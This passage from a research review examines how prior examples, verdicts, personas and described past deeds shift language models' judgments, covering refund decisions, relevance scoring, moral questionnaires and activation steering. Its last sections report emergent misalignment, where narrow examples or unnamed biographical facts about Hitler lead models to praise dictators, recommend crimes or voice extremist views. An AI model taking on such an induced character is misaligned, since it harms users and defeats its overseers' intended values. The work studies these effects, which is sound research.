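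As an invented example, suppose a claim has a strength of 50, the judge has in mind one hopeless claim (0) and one perfect claim (100), and w is 0.5. Next to three claims of strength 80, R is 0.5 because the claim is halfway up the range, but F is only 0.2 because just one of the five other claims is weaker, so the judgment is 0.35. Next to three claims of strength 20, R is still 0.5, but F is 0.8 and the judgment is 0.65. The same claim can therefore look worse next to stronger ones.

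The formula predicts equal shifts up and down in this example, but DeepSeek's approval fell by 22.3 points and rose by only 6.7. A symmetrical effect of 13 to 15 points would just about fit both intervals. Discriminative inference doesn't explain the imbalance any better, since the Steam customer should look good next to a banned account and a purchase from 200 days ago. Deniable cases may also prime the model with reasons to refuse, which would cancel part of the benefit of the comparison.

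A model might also judge the past cases without writing down its verdicts, then favor the same verdicts on the new case. If that were the main effect, past cases it would approve of would raise its approval of the new case, but they lowered it.

### Why the human answers don't settle it

The approvable cases might lower approval by helping the model notice a real flaw in the request. If so, approval should fall mainly for requests that people would deny. The three annotators judged 40 of the 65 requests using only the policy and the facts, and agreed on a final answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20 and found too little information to decide one.

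The facts effect was −24.6 points on the requests that the annotators approved and −23.3 on those they denied. The approvable cases pushed DeepSeek away from the human answer on the first group, so the effect can't be only a correction toward human answers. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so the drop could be quite a bit larger in one group than in the other.

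Even a precise comparison would not separate discriminative inference from a rising standard, because both predict less favorable judgments of requests that people approve. A model can judge the Steam customer less favorably because of an extra hour of play that the annotators were willing to excuse, or because the people in neighboring cases have stronger claims.

A rising standard and discriminative inference predict different results only when the approvable past cases contain nothing that the request lacks. If those cases qualify under a rule unrelated to the features that would make the request approvable, a rising standard would still lower approval, but discriminative inference would not.

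Cases from a different request come close to this test but rarely meet it. For 52 of the 65 requests, all three approvable cases from the other request relied on a rule that the request's own approvable near-copies also used. For nine more, one or two of the three did, which leaves only four requests with no overlap. Across the 13 requests without complete overlap, the facts effect was −28.2 points, with an interval from −50.0 to 9.3. This is consistent with a rising standard, but 13 requests are too few to support a conclusion, and nine of them still overlap in part.

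### An older result from judging search results

Earlier research found that models judge an item more harshly after good ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate how well text passages answer a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch had two versions. One began with four or eight passages that people had rated 3, and the other with the same number that people had rated 0. Both then continued with the same passages, which people had rated 2.

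GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later passages lower scores when the batch began with highly relevant ones. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4 gave the later passages an average score of 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. Human assessors showed the same tendency in a 2013 study by Scholer and colleagues. The effect is called threshold priming because the earlier items seem to set the standard for judging the later ones.

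Llama 2 70B showed the effect only in the shortest batches. In the longest, it gave slightly higher scores after highly relevant passages, though this reversal was barely significant. The models are also old now. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, found that telling models to adopt certain personalities often shrank the effect, but they also tested older models, and no personality worked best for all of them.

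Despite its name, threshold priming doesn't support the priming account by itself. The models scored all the passages in one answer, so they had both read and scored the earlier passages before they scored the later ones. The experiment can't show whether reading a good passage or giving it a high score lowered the later scores.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted a proposal 73.0% of the time when it had just rejected one and 66.6% when it had just accepted one.

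Up to 3.4 points of that gap could arise because each proposal appears only once per series, so the proposals left after a good one are slightly weaker on average. In Li and Ding's statistical model, which estimates each proposal's quality separately, an acceptance still made the next one less likely for all three language models. But here too the verdict was the language model's own and tended to follow the proposal's quality, so the facts and the verdict changed together.

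### What this could mean for moral dilemmas

No published experiment appears to have varied the facts and the verdicts of earlier moral dilemmas separately in this way. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of when models recommend deception, cites an old finding that a bad deed seems milder after a worse one. But its experiments presented each dilemma on its own, and it notes that it did not investigate the effect of showing dilemmas as examples or in a sequence.

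*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest moral parallel in people to the facts effect. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether researchers could conduct each of 240 proposed studies. For some participants, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. These participants then rejected ethically ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while those who kept seeing the same mix did not. As with the refund requests, an unclear case was judged more harshly among good ones. If the participants' recent approvals had made them more likely to approve the next proposal, they would have rejected ambiguous proposals less often instead of more.

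In the trolley studies, by contrast, the facts of the earlier case seem to push the same way as its verdict. People rate pulling the lever in Switch lower after Footbridge, a case they mostly condemn, and in Wiegmann and Okan's experiments they did so even when they had read Footbridge without judging it. If Footbridge worked like a deniable refund request, it would make Switch look better by comparison. Either people read trolley cases differently from how models read refund requests, or a case about killing suggests a principle that a case about playtime doesn't.

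Footbridge also resembles Switch only as one customer's refund request resembles another's, not as a near-copy. With refund requests related in that way, verdicts had little effect on DeepSeek and facts had more. If models treat dilemmas like refunds, writing "not permissible" under Footbridge might barely change approval of Switch, or even raise it. Switch is a poor case for testing this, since the models Himmelreich tested approved of pulling the lever almost every time.

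Footbridge would be a better test case for a model such as o3-mini, which approved of the push in 53% of runs. One near-copy could replace the man with a heavy sandbag, which nearly everyone would approve of pushing. Another could keep the man but make the push save nobody. A researcher would put each version before Footbridge with "permissible", with "not permissible" and with no verdict. If the refund results carry over, approval of pushing the man would fall after the sandbag version with no verdict, and would be higher after either version marked "permissible" than after the same version marked "not permissible".

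Separating a rising standard from discriminative inference would be harder. Yao and colleagues could check which numbered rule each refund case relied on, but moral dilemmas don't come with numbered rules. An acceptable act that seems unrelated to Footbridge, such as breaking a promise in order to take an injured stranger to a hospital, may still differ from the push in that nobody dies. The researcher would have to decide beforehand which features count as shared, and people with different moral theories would choose different features.

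## Does a model follow its own earlier verdicts, and do more of them matter more?

The refund experiments included at most three past cases before a request. A real conversation can contain dozens of earlier judgments, some or all of which the model may have made itself. Under the conditioning account, each additional verdict should give the model more evidence about what kind of judge it is continuing, until little uncertainty remains. The consistency account instead predicts that the model should follow only its own earlier verdicts.

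Temkit ran the largest test of how the number of earlier verdicts affects a model's answers, with 12 models and 84,088 answers. The single-author preprint covers code, forum comments and meals, so it is evidence about yes-or-no judging in general. Only the question about comments ("Is this comment appropriate?") is close to a moral one.

### Five to fifty earlier answers

For each subject, Temkit collected 110 items that were obvious to judge, such as grilled salmon with vegetables or deep-fried butter sticks with soda. A conversation began with 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these items, each followed by a "yes" or "no". The answers in this history were mostly "no" (90%), mostly "yes" or evenly balanced. The model then judged one of 63 test items, ten times after each kind of history and ten times with no history.

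Temkit, not the models, supplied these earlier answers, and they were all correct. A history of mostly "no" answers therefore also contained mostly bad code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals. The facts and the verdicts changed together, as they did with whole past cases in the refund experiments.

Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history. Larger models shifted less, averaging 3.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12.0 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Shifts averaged 13.5 points on the items where a model's ten answers had been most evenly split, and 4.1 on items it had always answered the same way. Regardless of direction, answers moved by an average of 16.9 points after mostly-"no" histories and 11.1 after mostly-"yes"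 histories.

The number of earlier answers made almost no difference to the size of the score (correlation −0.001). Temkit concludes that models quickly pick up the prevailing answer and lean toward it, and that further repetition has no added effect.

### Which way did the answers move?

The size of these shifts is clearer than their direction. Temkit's score is how often a model gives a target answer after a history minus how often it gives that answer without one. The target is "no" for mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" for mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history should therefore mean that the model answered "no" less often, but the paper's main text describes it as a move toward "no".

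| Earlier answers | Reported score (points) | Meaning under the formula | Meaning in the paper's main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 | "Yes" more often | "No" more often |
| Balanced | −10.1 | "Yes" more often | "No" more often |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 | "Yes" more often | "Yes" more often |

The reported average of about five points uses the main text's interpretation, in which two moves toward "no" outweigh one toward "yes". Under the formula, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by 8.9 points on average.

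Several details in the paper support the formula. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" inappropriate in all ten tries without a history, but appropriate in all ten after a mostly-"no" history. Temkit scores this item −1, the lowest possible score, which indicates a move away from "no".

The code results suggest the same thing. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of 13% and 14% as the first word of their answer. Every history in that test, whether mostly "yes" or mostly "no", raised this probability. On the same code, mostly-"no" histories of 50 turns produced an average score of −39 points for these two models. "No" can't become 39 points more likely if it starts at around 87%, so the negative scores must mean more approval here, unless the first word was a very poor guide to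 the answer.

If the formula applies to all the data, models approved the same items about 6 points more often after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones. That would be a contrast effect rather than conformity, and it would match the facts effect in the refund experiments. For example, a mediocre piece of code may look better after a series of snippets with obvious security holes. Temkit has published the raw responses, so recounting them could settle the direction of the effect for all 12 models.

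### Does a flat curve rule out accumulating evidence?

Fifty turns have no more effect than 5, whichever direction the verdicts shift. The conditioning account can explain this, although Temkit argues that it is evidence against gradual Bayesian updating. In that account, a model's verdicts stop changing once it is nearly certain which judge gave the earlier ones. In the earlier example with an outcome-minded and a rule-minded judge, four approvals raise the chance of approving the next push from 26% to 78%. A fifth raises it to 79.5%, and the next 45 add only half a point, up to the ceiling of 80%.

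In this case, an experiment that compared 5 examples with 50 would find a flat curve, even though the model had updated on every example. Temkit has no data on one to four turns, where almost all of the change in this case occurs. Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas did involve moral choices, and the results fit this pattern. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o shifted much more after five examples than after one, but hardly more after ten than after five.

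Temkit's histories may also have contained little evidence about the judge. Any competent reviewer would reject code that exposes a database to attackers, so 50 such rejections reveal hardly more about the reviewer's standard than five do. The conditioning account therefore predicts a flat curve for such cases and little effect from the mix of verdicts. The mix did have little effect in code review. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama, balanced histories of 50 turns gave scores of −30 and −45, an average of −37.5, while mostly-"no" histories of the same length gave −39.

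These figures undermine another of Temkit's findings, that the position of the earlier answers doesn't matter. Temkit placed five "no" turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout, and filled the other 45 turns with balanced answers. The scores were −36, −39 and −38. Balanced histories alone produced −37.5, so the five turns had no detectable effect in any position. The experiment therefore can't show whether their position matters when they do have an effect.

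When the earlier turns were 50 general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, instead of judgments of code, the score was −5 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and −18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing other code judged, not from the length of the conversation.

The models may have been learning from the earlier verdicts how strict to be. A third of the test items were good code, so a model that approves only 13% of all items is rejecting most of the good code. An earlier approval of an ordinary snippet suggests that "production-ready" has a less demanding meaning in this conversation. Learning strictness this way is a form of conditioning, but it can't easily explain the whole shift, because a mostly-"no" history of five turns contains at most one approval and still produced a score of −32.

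A flat curve could also appear if a few short questions and answers changed a model's answering habits, for example by making it more likely to say "yes", without it inferring any standard. Temkit partly addressed this by replacing "Is this code production-ready?" with "Should this code be rejected?" The larger effect of mostly-"no" histories shrank slightly in GPT-4.1 Nano and disappeared in Llama, but with only 21 items per model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

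That experiment also reversed the question in both the history and the test item, so the model could keep using each word as before. Reversing it only for the test item, as suggested earlier for Footbridge and Switch, would be a clearer test, because a looser standard would then lead to "no" while a habit of saying "yes" would still lead to "yes".

The flat average also hides differences between models. In the test of first words, Llama's probability of "yes" was higher after 50 turns than after five, by 13 points when the earlier answers were mostly "yes" and by 4 points when they were mostly "no". Both increases were statistically significant. The corresponding differences for GPT-4.1 Nano were borderline or within chance.

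### When the model gives the earlier answers

In a smaller experiment, Temkit had three small models judge all 21 test items on a subject in one conversation, with each model's own answers left in the context. When the good items came first, then the unclear ones, then the bad ones, the average score was −1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When good and bad items alternated, it was −11.6 points, which was clearly different from zero.

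In the sorted order, the rate of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item. Temkit suggests that early approvals encourage more approvals and later rejections encourage more rejections. But the bad items came last, as Temkit acknowledges, so a model that judged every item separately would also have rejected more toward the end.

The result for the alternating order is harder to explain by conditioning. A model's own verdicts should make its answers within a conversation consistent with each other without changing the average over many conversations. The average shift of 11.6 points therefore needs another cause, such as the content of the other items or a departure from ideal conditioning. As in the main experiment, it isn't clear from the score whether these models became stricter or more lenient.

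Yao and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which DeepSeek itself decided three clear-cut refund or claim cases before each borderline request. It decided all 768 of these earlier cases as the rules required, so its verdicts always agreed with the facts.

The result was a shift of 9.4 points away from the earlier verdicts (95% interval −26.8 to 5.4 points, p = 0.13). The researchers had decided in advance to count the effect only if it was negative, at least 8 points in size and statistically distinguishable from zero, and it failed the last condition.

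The interval still excludes a net shift of more than about 5 points toward DeepSeek's own earlier verdicts.

Another of their experiments tested whether a model's own decisions protect it from wrong verdicts by others. The researchers reversed a random quarter of the verdicts in a store of past cases and showed DeepSeek the three cases most similar to each request. Its decisions moved 15.7 points toward the errors. When DeepSeek had first decided three other borderline requests in the same conversation, its decisions moved 14.7 points. Its own earlier decisions gave it no noticeable protection, although the intervals were too wide to rule out a modest effect.

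### A long session of moral judgments

The best available evidence on a model's own moral verdicts comes from a check on an experiment in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). The experiment tested how models divide scarce medical treatment. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged their health by drinking heavily, taking drugs or smoking. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide randomly.

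The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each model played a participant in a survey. In one session it read 18 versions of the story, which combined three kinds of behavior with six accounts of what the patient knew about the risks. It answered five questions about each version, and all of its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. The researchers then asked every question again in a separate prompt that contained only the scenario.

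Models chose the random option in 83% of cases in the long sessions and in 64% when they answered each question separately. Random allocation was the most common choice in both formats, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the format did not create their main findings. But the 19-point shift is large when considering order effects, and it exceeds the average effect of added text in Blandfort and colleagues' triage experiments.

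If models conditioned ideally on their own answers, the average would move only if the questions themselves carried evidence, which they probably did in this survey. One of the five questions asked whether deciding based on the patient's behavior would be unfair, and models mostly agreed that it would, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. From the second scenario on, the model had this question and its own answer in context when it allocated the kidney.

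All three accounts can explain why that would lead to more random choices. The question might suggest to the model that the survey is about fairness, and so what kind of judge is expected. It might make fairness more prominent whatever the model answered, as the priming account predicts. Or a model that had called the use of past behavior unfair might choose randomly to avoid contradicting itself. Copying could also contribute, if a model that had chosen "randomly" several times repeated the most frequent answer.

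Two changes to the survey would help to separate these explanations. The first is to remove the fairness question, which should shrink the shift if the question caused it, but not if the models were only repeating their earlier allocations. The second is to keep the question but replace the model's answer with "strongly disagree". The priming account predicts that random choices would stay about as common, while the conditioning account predicts fewer of them. The consistency account does not predict this drop if models stay consistent only with verdicts they really gave, though a model may be unable to tell that its answer was edited.

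The models' ratings shifted less than their allocations, and not always in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behavior at about 4.4 in the long sessions and 4.0 when asked separately. Ratings of responsibility for the disease were also higher in the long sessions, by 0.21 points, but ratings of responsibility for losing the kidney were 0.15 points lower. So the models don't seem to have a general habit of agreeing more, or giving higher numbers, as a conversation goes on.

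Of 130 comparisons between the two formats, 72% were statistically significant. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats answers as independent, but answers in one session can influence each other. The researchers also didn't vary the number of earlier scenarios, so there is no curve for moral verdicts to compare with Temkit's.

### Reasons that arrive one at a time

Tennant and colleagues varied the length of moral conversations differently. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The simulated user gave one reason for an action and one against it, either together in the first message or in two messages with a reply from the model between them. At the end, the user asked, "So what do I do?"

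In 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, splitting the reasons over two messages changed whether the model recommended the action. On average, the order of the reasons had a statistically clear effect only when they were split, and the final advice then leaned toward the reason given last.

A strong tendency toward consistency would have produced the opposite result. The model had already replied to the earlier reason when it received the later one, so it should have kept its first opinion. However, the first replies may have been too tentative to count as verdicts. In one published conversation, a user asked whether to expose a resort's management and at first mentioned only the pleasant vacation. Claude argued for reporting serious wrongdoing but ended by asking what exactly the user was weighing.

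By the last question the model had heard both reasons, whichever came first, so new information doesn't justify the difference in its advice. It may have treated the later message as a sign of what the user wanted to hear. Tennant and colleagues found that stating the user's opinion outright moved the judgments of GPT and both Gemini models toward that opinion, but only by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude showed no significant shift toward the user's opinion, yet the order of the reasons also affected its advice, so a tendency to please the user can't easily explain the whole effect.

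Adding a turn in which the user remarked on the weather before asking the final question did not change the models' judgments on average. This resembles Temkit's result with general-knowledge questions, where a long but irrelevant history had much less effect than a history of judgments.

Some of the changed recommendations may be noise. Tennant and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and one sampling seed for each model, and didn't report how often the advice changes when an identical conversation is repeated. Each conversation concerned a single dilemma and had at most five user turns after the opening message. The study shows that a model's advice can change during a discussion, but it doesn't test whether a verdict on one dilemma carries over to the next.

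## Do personas and descriptions of past conduct work like examples?

A prompt can shift a model's choices without containing any earlier verdict, for example by telling the model to answer as a certain character or mentioning something that character did last week. On the conditioning account, such material works much like a set of exemplars, because the model uses both to work out whose judgments it is continuing. With exemplars, the model has to infer the judge that a persona would name.

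In the earlier example with two judges, telling the model to be the outcome-minded judge would have about the same effect as showing it four "permissible" verdicts on similar cases. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes the same comparison, treating the persona as a hidden task and each statement the persona would make as a sample from that task.

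Personas and exemplars are not interchangeable, though. In the triage experiments of Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning strengthened the effect of exemplars but weakened that of personas. One reason may be that a persona such as "a left-handed person" doesn't specify how that person would choose, so a model that reasons about it may conclude that a left-handed person would also save the larger group.

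### Naming a character or describing one

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the two methods directly, though not on moral verdicts. Their 15 historical characters were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. One version of the prompt named the character and described their era and way of speaking. The other gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming them.

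The researchers then asked the model, Llama 3.3 70B, for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, and counted the answers that fitted the character. They also asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate from 0 to 100 how well those answers fitted.

| What the prompt contained | Identity answers that fitted | Rating of the open answers |
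|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5 |
| 4 facts | 0.3% | 3 |
| 8 facts | 15% | 7 |
| 15 facts | 37% | 26 |
| 32 facts | 50% | 30 |
| Name and description | 100% | 59 |

The 50% is an average of very different results. With enough facts, the model took on the most famous characters in 80% to 100% of its answers and the most obscure ones in none. Facts work only if they point to someone the model already knows well, whereas a name identifies the character directly.

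The comparison favors naming the person, because that prompt also included an instruction (in the published example, never to break character), while the lists of facts came with none. A fairer test would add "answer as the person these facts describe" to the lists.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the model's internal signals changed along with its answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses those signals to separate true statements from false ones. A model playing Darwin will state that light travels through an invisible ether, but the probe still scored such claims close to the false ones. Naming the character and listing facts both changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores.

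The probe did detect a small selective shift, scoring false statements as somewhat less false when the character would have believed them. On Llama, 32 random facts from the other characters' lives produced about three quarters of this shift, so most of it came from reading about historical lives in general. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts from the character's own life produced it.

### A moral questionnaire and 100 personas

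Research on personas and morality mostly uses questionnaires, which ask about principles instead of cases. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty to their group, authority and purity. For each of its 30 questions, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a moral statement.

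Each model answered as 100 different personas, ten times per question. The researchers asked one question at a time, so a model's earlier answers could not affect later ones. They then calculated two measures:

robustness: R = 1 / σ̄

susceptibility: S = average of τ over the 30 questions

σ̄ is the standard deviation of one persona's ten ratings of the same question, averaged over all personas and questions. For each question, τ is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings. A model is robust if the same persona gives the same rating every time, and susceptible if different personas give different ratings.

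Robustness varied about 33-fold between models, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These values correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.009 points when the same question was repeated. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Even in the least robust models, changing the persona therefore spread the ratings at least twice as widely as repeating the question did.

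Part of the gap between the two measures comes from the temperature, which Costa and colleagues set to 0.1. A low temperature makes a slightly more likely answer almost certain. Suppose two models each choose between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4. At temperature 1, the first gives a 4 60% of the time and the second 75% of the time, and their standard deviations are almost equal. At temperature 0.1, the odds of a 4 rise to about 58 to 1 and 59,000 to 1, and the first model's standard deviation is 31 times the second's. For the OpenAI models, the researchers could calculate robustness at many temperatures, and the differences between models did grow as the temperature fell.

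Robustness depended almost entirely on which company made the model, while susceptibility showed no clear pattern by company. Costa and colleagues conclude that training as an assistant determines robustness and the earlier training on text determines susceptibility. The evidence is indirect because models from the same company usually share much of their training text too.

For moral verdicts, susceptibility matters more than robustness because it measures how far the answer moves when the persona changes. Robustness measures how many questions remain borderline when the persona stays the same. The two were essentially uncorrelated across the 15 models (correlation −0.03), so a model that always gives the same answer under one persona can still give a very different answer under another.

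### Values that personas hardly move

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) found that personas shift some values much more than others. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using personas with randomly drawn details such as age, income, religion, occupation and country. Each model answered as 200 personas, and on average about 60% of them chose the same one of six options for a given question. Repeating the experiment with new sets of personas gave nearly identical results.

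About 90% of answers to questions about harm and fairness fell on two neighboring options, compared with 62% to 68% for loyalty, authority and purity. A persona's religion had a large effect on how much it valued tradition, with average scores ranging from 2.5 for personas without a religion to 4.3 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had little effect on concern for the welfare of all people, and sex had almost no effect on anything.

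Lee and colleagues call this inertia and attribute much of it to training that rewards avoiding harm. Under the conditioning account, the models could instead be responding correctly to uninformative evidence. Hardly any Protestant clerk or Buddhist farmer approves of hurting a defenseless animal, so learning that the judge is one of them should not change the answer. A person's religion is evidence about their views on tradition, and the models' answers about tradition did change. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with real people of the same backgrounds.

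Personas with a more distinctive outlook can probably move these values further. One of Costa and colleagues' personas lowered the average ratings on all five moral foundations, with the largest drops in loyalty, authority and purity.

### What Alex did last week

A description of past conduct falls between a persona and an exemplar. Like a persona, it describes a character, but it gives only a single act from which the model has to infer the rest. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested whether describing such an act changes what a model does when it plays the character. Their experiment concerns the character's own choices, so it is not direct evidence about how models judge other people's acts.

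In one example, the prompt gives the model the role of Alex and describes one thing Alex did last week. It then presents an unrelated decision, in which Alex can return all, half or none of the €30 that a utility company credited to Alex by mistake. The decision stays the same, while last week's act varies between a good deed, a bad deed and something neutral, such as "having an opinion".

The deeds came from an existing collection of everyday behavior that people had rated, and the researchers kept only those on which at least 80% of the raters agreed. The 120 decisions concerned helping, fairness, honesty and effort, and each offered a generous, a middling and a selfish option. La Cava and Tagarelli rotated the letters of the options so that any preference for a particular letter would cancel out, and they read the probability of each letter directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

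The study used eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows how many percentage points the deed added to the probability of the most moral option, compared with the neutral record. An asterisk marks shifts that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | After a good deed | After a bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 |
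| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

A good deed made the moral choice more likely in every model, so none showed the moral licensing that psychologists sometimes find in people. On average, good deeds raised the likelihood of the moral choice by 3.4 points and bad deeds lowered it by 1.5 points. La Cava and Tagarelli write that good deeds had the larger effect in all models except OLMo 2 1B, where they found no effect, but in their figures bad deeds had the larger effect in OLMo 2 7B.

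This imbalance is the reverse of those in the trolley and refund experiments, where condemned acts and DENY verdicts had the stronger effects. The bad deeds may have been milder than the good deeds were good, which the ratings can't rule out because they recorded only whether a deed was good or bad. These models, all trained as assistants, may also start out so unlikely to play a selfish character that one bad deed isn't enough to make them do it.

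### Whose deed it was, and how many there were

If the model infers Alex's character from the deed, the same deed by someone else should matter much less. La Cava and Tagarelli tested this by attributing the good deed to another named person. The effect clearly weakened in four of the eight models (Gemma 2 9B, both Llama models and Ministral), but in three of those four, the other person's deed still made the moral choice clearly more likely than the neutral record did.

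Averaged over all eight models, another person's good deed had about 60% of the effect of Alex's own, calculated from the published log-odds. An inference about Alex's character can therefore explain at most part of the shift. The rest could come from an inference about the kind of story this is, since a story that mentions one kind person may well contain others. It could also be priming, where reading about anyone's kindness makes the kind option more prominent.

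Another control used pleasant events with no moral content. These shifted choices toward the moral option in three models. Good deeds had a larger estimated effect than pleasant events in all eight models, but the difference was clear in only two, OLMo 2 1B and Ministral, where both effects were tiny. The prompting experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that the morality of the deed matters.

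In another experiment, the record listed three events, and up to three of them were good deeds. In five models, each additional good deed made the moral choice more likely. The second and third deeds each roughly doubled the odds of that choice for Gemma 2 9B and raised them by about 11% for Llama 3.2 3B. The conditioning account predicts steady gains in log-odds like these, though a series of three is too short to show an S-shaped curve.

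Only Llama 3.2 3B became steadily less moral as bad deeds accumulated. Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral moved toward the moral choice after several bad deeds, as if the character were making up for them. People sometimes do this too, and it is common in stories about remorse, so the models may have learned it from accounts of real people or from such stories.

### Adding a good past without mentioning one

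La Cava and Tagarelli then looked for the effect inside the models. They recorded each model's internal signals after good deeds and after neutral records, and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages is called a direction, a list of numbers that represents how a good deed typically changes the signals at a given layer. They calculated it from 180 pairs of deeds and decisions and used a separate set to choose the layer.

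Next they gave each model prompts with neutral records and added the direction to its signals, at about 10% of the signals' usual size. This raised the probability of the moral choice by as much as 17 percentage points (in Gemma 2 2B). Subtracting the direction lowered it by as much as 16 points (in Gemma 2 9B). The shifts were statistically clear in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign (adding or subtracting).

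In one decision, Casey can hold a place in a queue so that a friend keeps an appointment. Casey's record mentions only a change in appearance. Gemma 2 2B gave the most helpful option a 30% probability. Adding the direction raised this to 99.5%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.9%.

The direction reflects more than a pleasant mood, since one calculated in the same way from the pleasant events had a smaller effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons. La Cava and Tagarelli had chosen the layers partly for this difference, but they made the comparisons on new deeds and decisions. The direction also worked on 200 stories from a different dataset in five of the eight models, though in OLMo 2 1B it shifted those choices the wrong way.

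Bigelow and colleagues argued that steering and examples act on the same log-odds scale, so we can roughly convert the effect of steering into a number of good deeds. In the five models where each additional good deed kept increasing the effect, steering had the same effect as adding 1.5 to 8.7 deeds, with a median of 2.8.

It is less certain that a good deed in the prompt works through this direction. Adding the direction can change a choice, but showing that the model normally uses it would require removing it while the prompt contains a good deed and checking whether the shift disappears. One reason for doubt is that OLMo 2 7B's signals distinguished good deeds from neutral records fairly well, yet a good deed in the prompt barely changed its choices.

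### Narrow examples, broad character

If models infer a character from a few acts, examples on one subject should change their answers on others. Researchers first noticed such an effect, called emergent misalignment, in fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's parameters. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated things. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course.

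Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that examples in a prompt can do the same without any training. They tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families with harmless questions unrelated to the examples. After 16 narrow examples, 1% to 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Some misaligned answers appeared after as few as two examples. Reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect. Larger models were usually more susceptible, whereas in Temkit's yes-or-no judgments they shifted less.

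Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Instructions to put safety first made misaligned answers rarer, and instructions to put the context first made them more common. This result fits the conditioning account but doesn't establish it, because an instruction to follow the context would strengthen the examples' influence whether the model infers a reckless character from them or only copies their careless manner.

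A fine-tuning experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gives better evidence for a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions that four unrelated kinds of bad behavior share before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. The model therefore already had the bad character, and the narrow training brought it out. It is not known whether examples in a prompt activate the same directions.

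### From a biography to unrelated opinions

Berczi and colleagues gave models short questions and answers with unobjectionable facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler on half of the identity questions after about six facts and on nearly all of them after 15.

The model's answers on unrelated matters also changed. The researchers asked five questions, on topics such as gender roles and dinner party guests, and scored how well the answers fitted an aligned assistant. The score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74, mostly because the character had little to disagree with in the questions about AI and society. No fact in the prompt expressed a moral or political opinion, so the model can't have copied the opinions from it.

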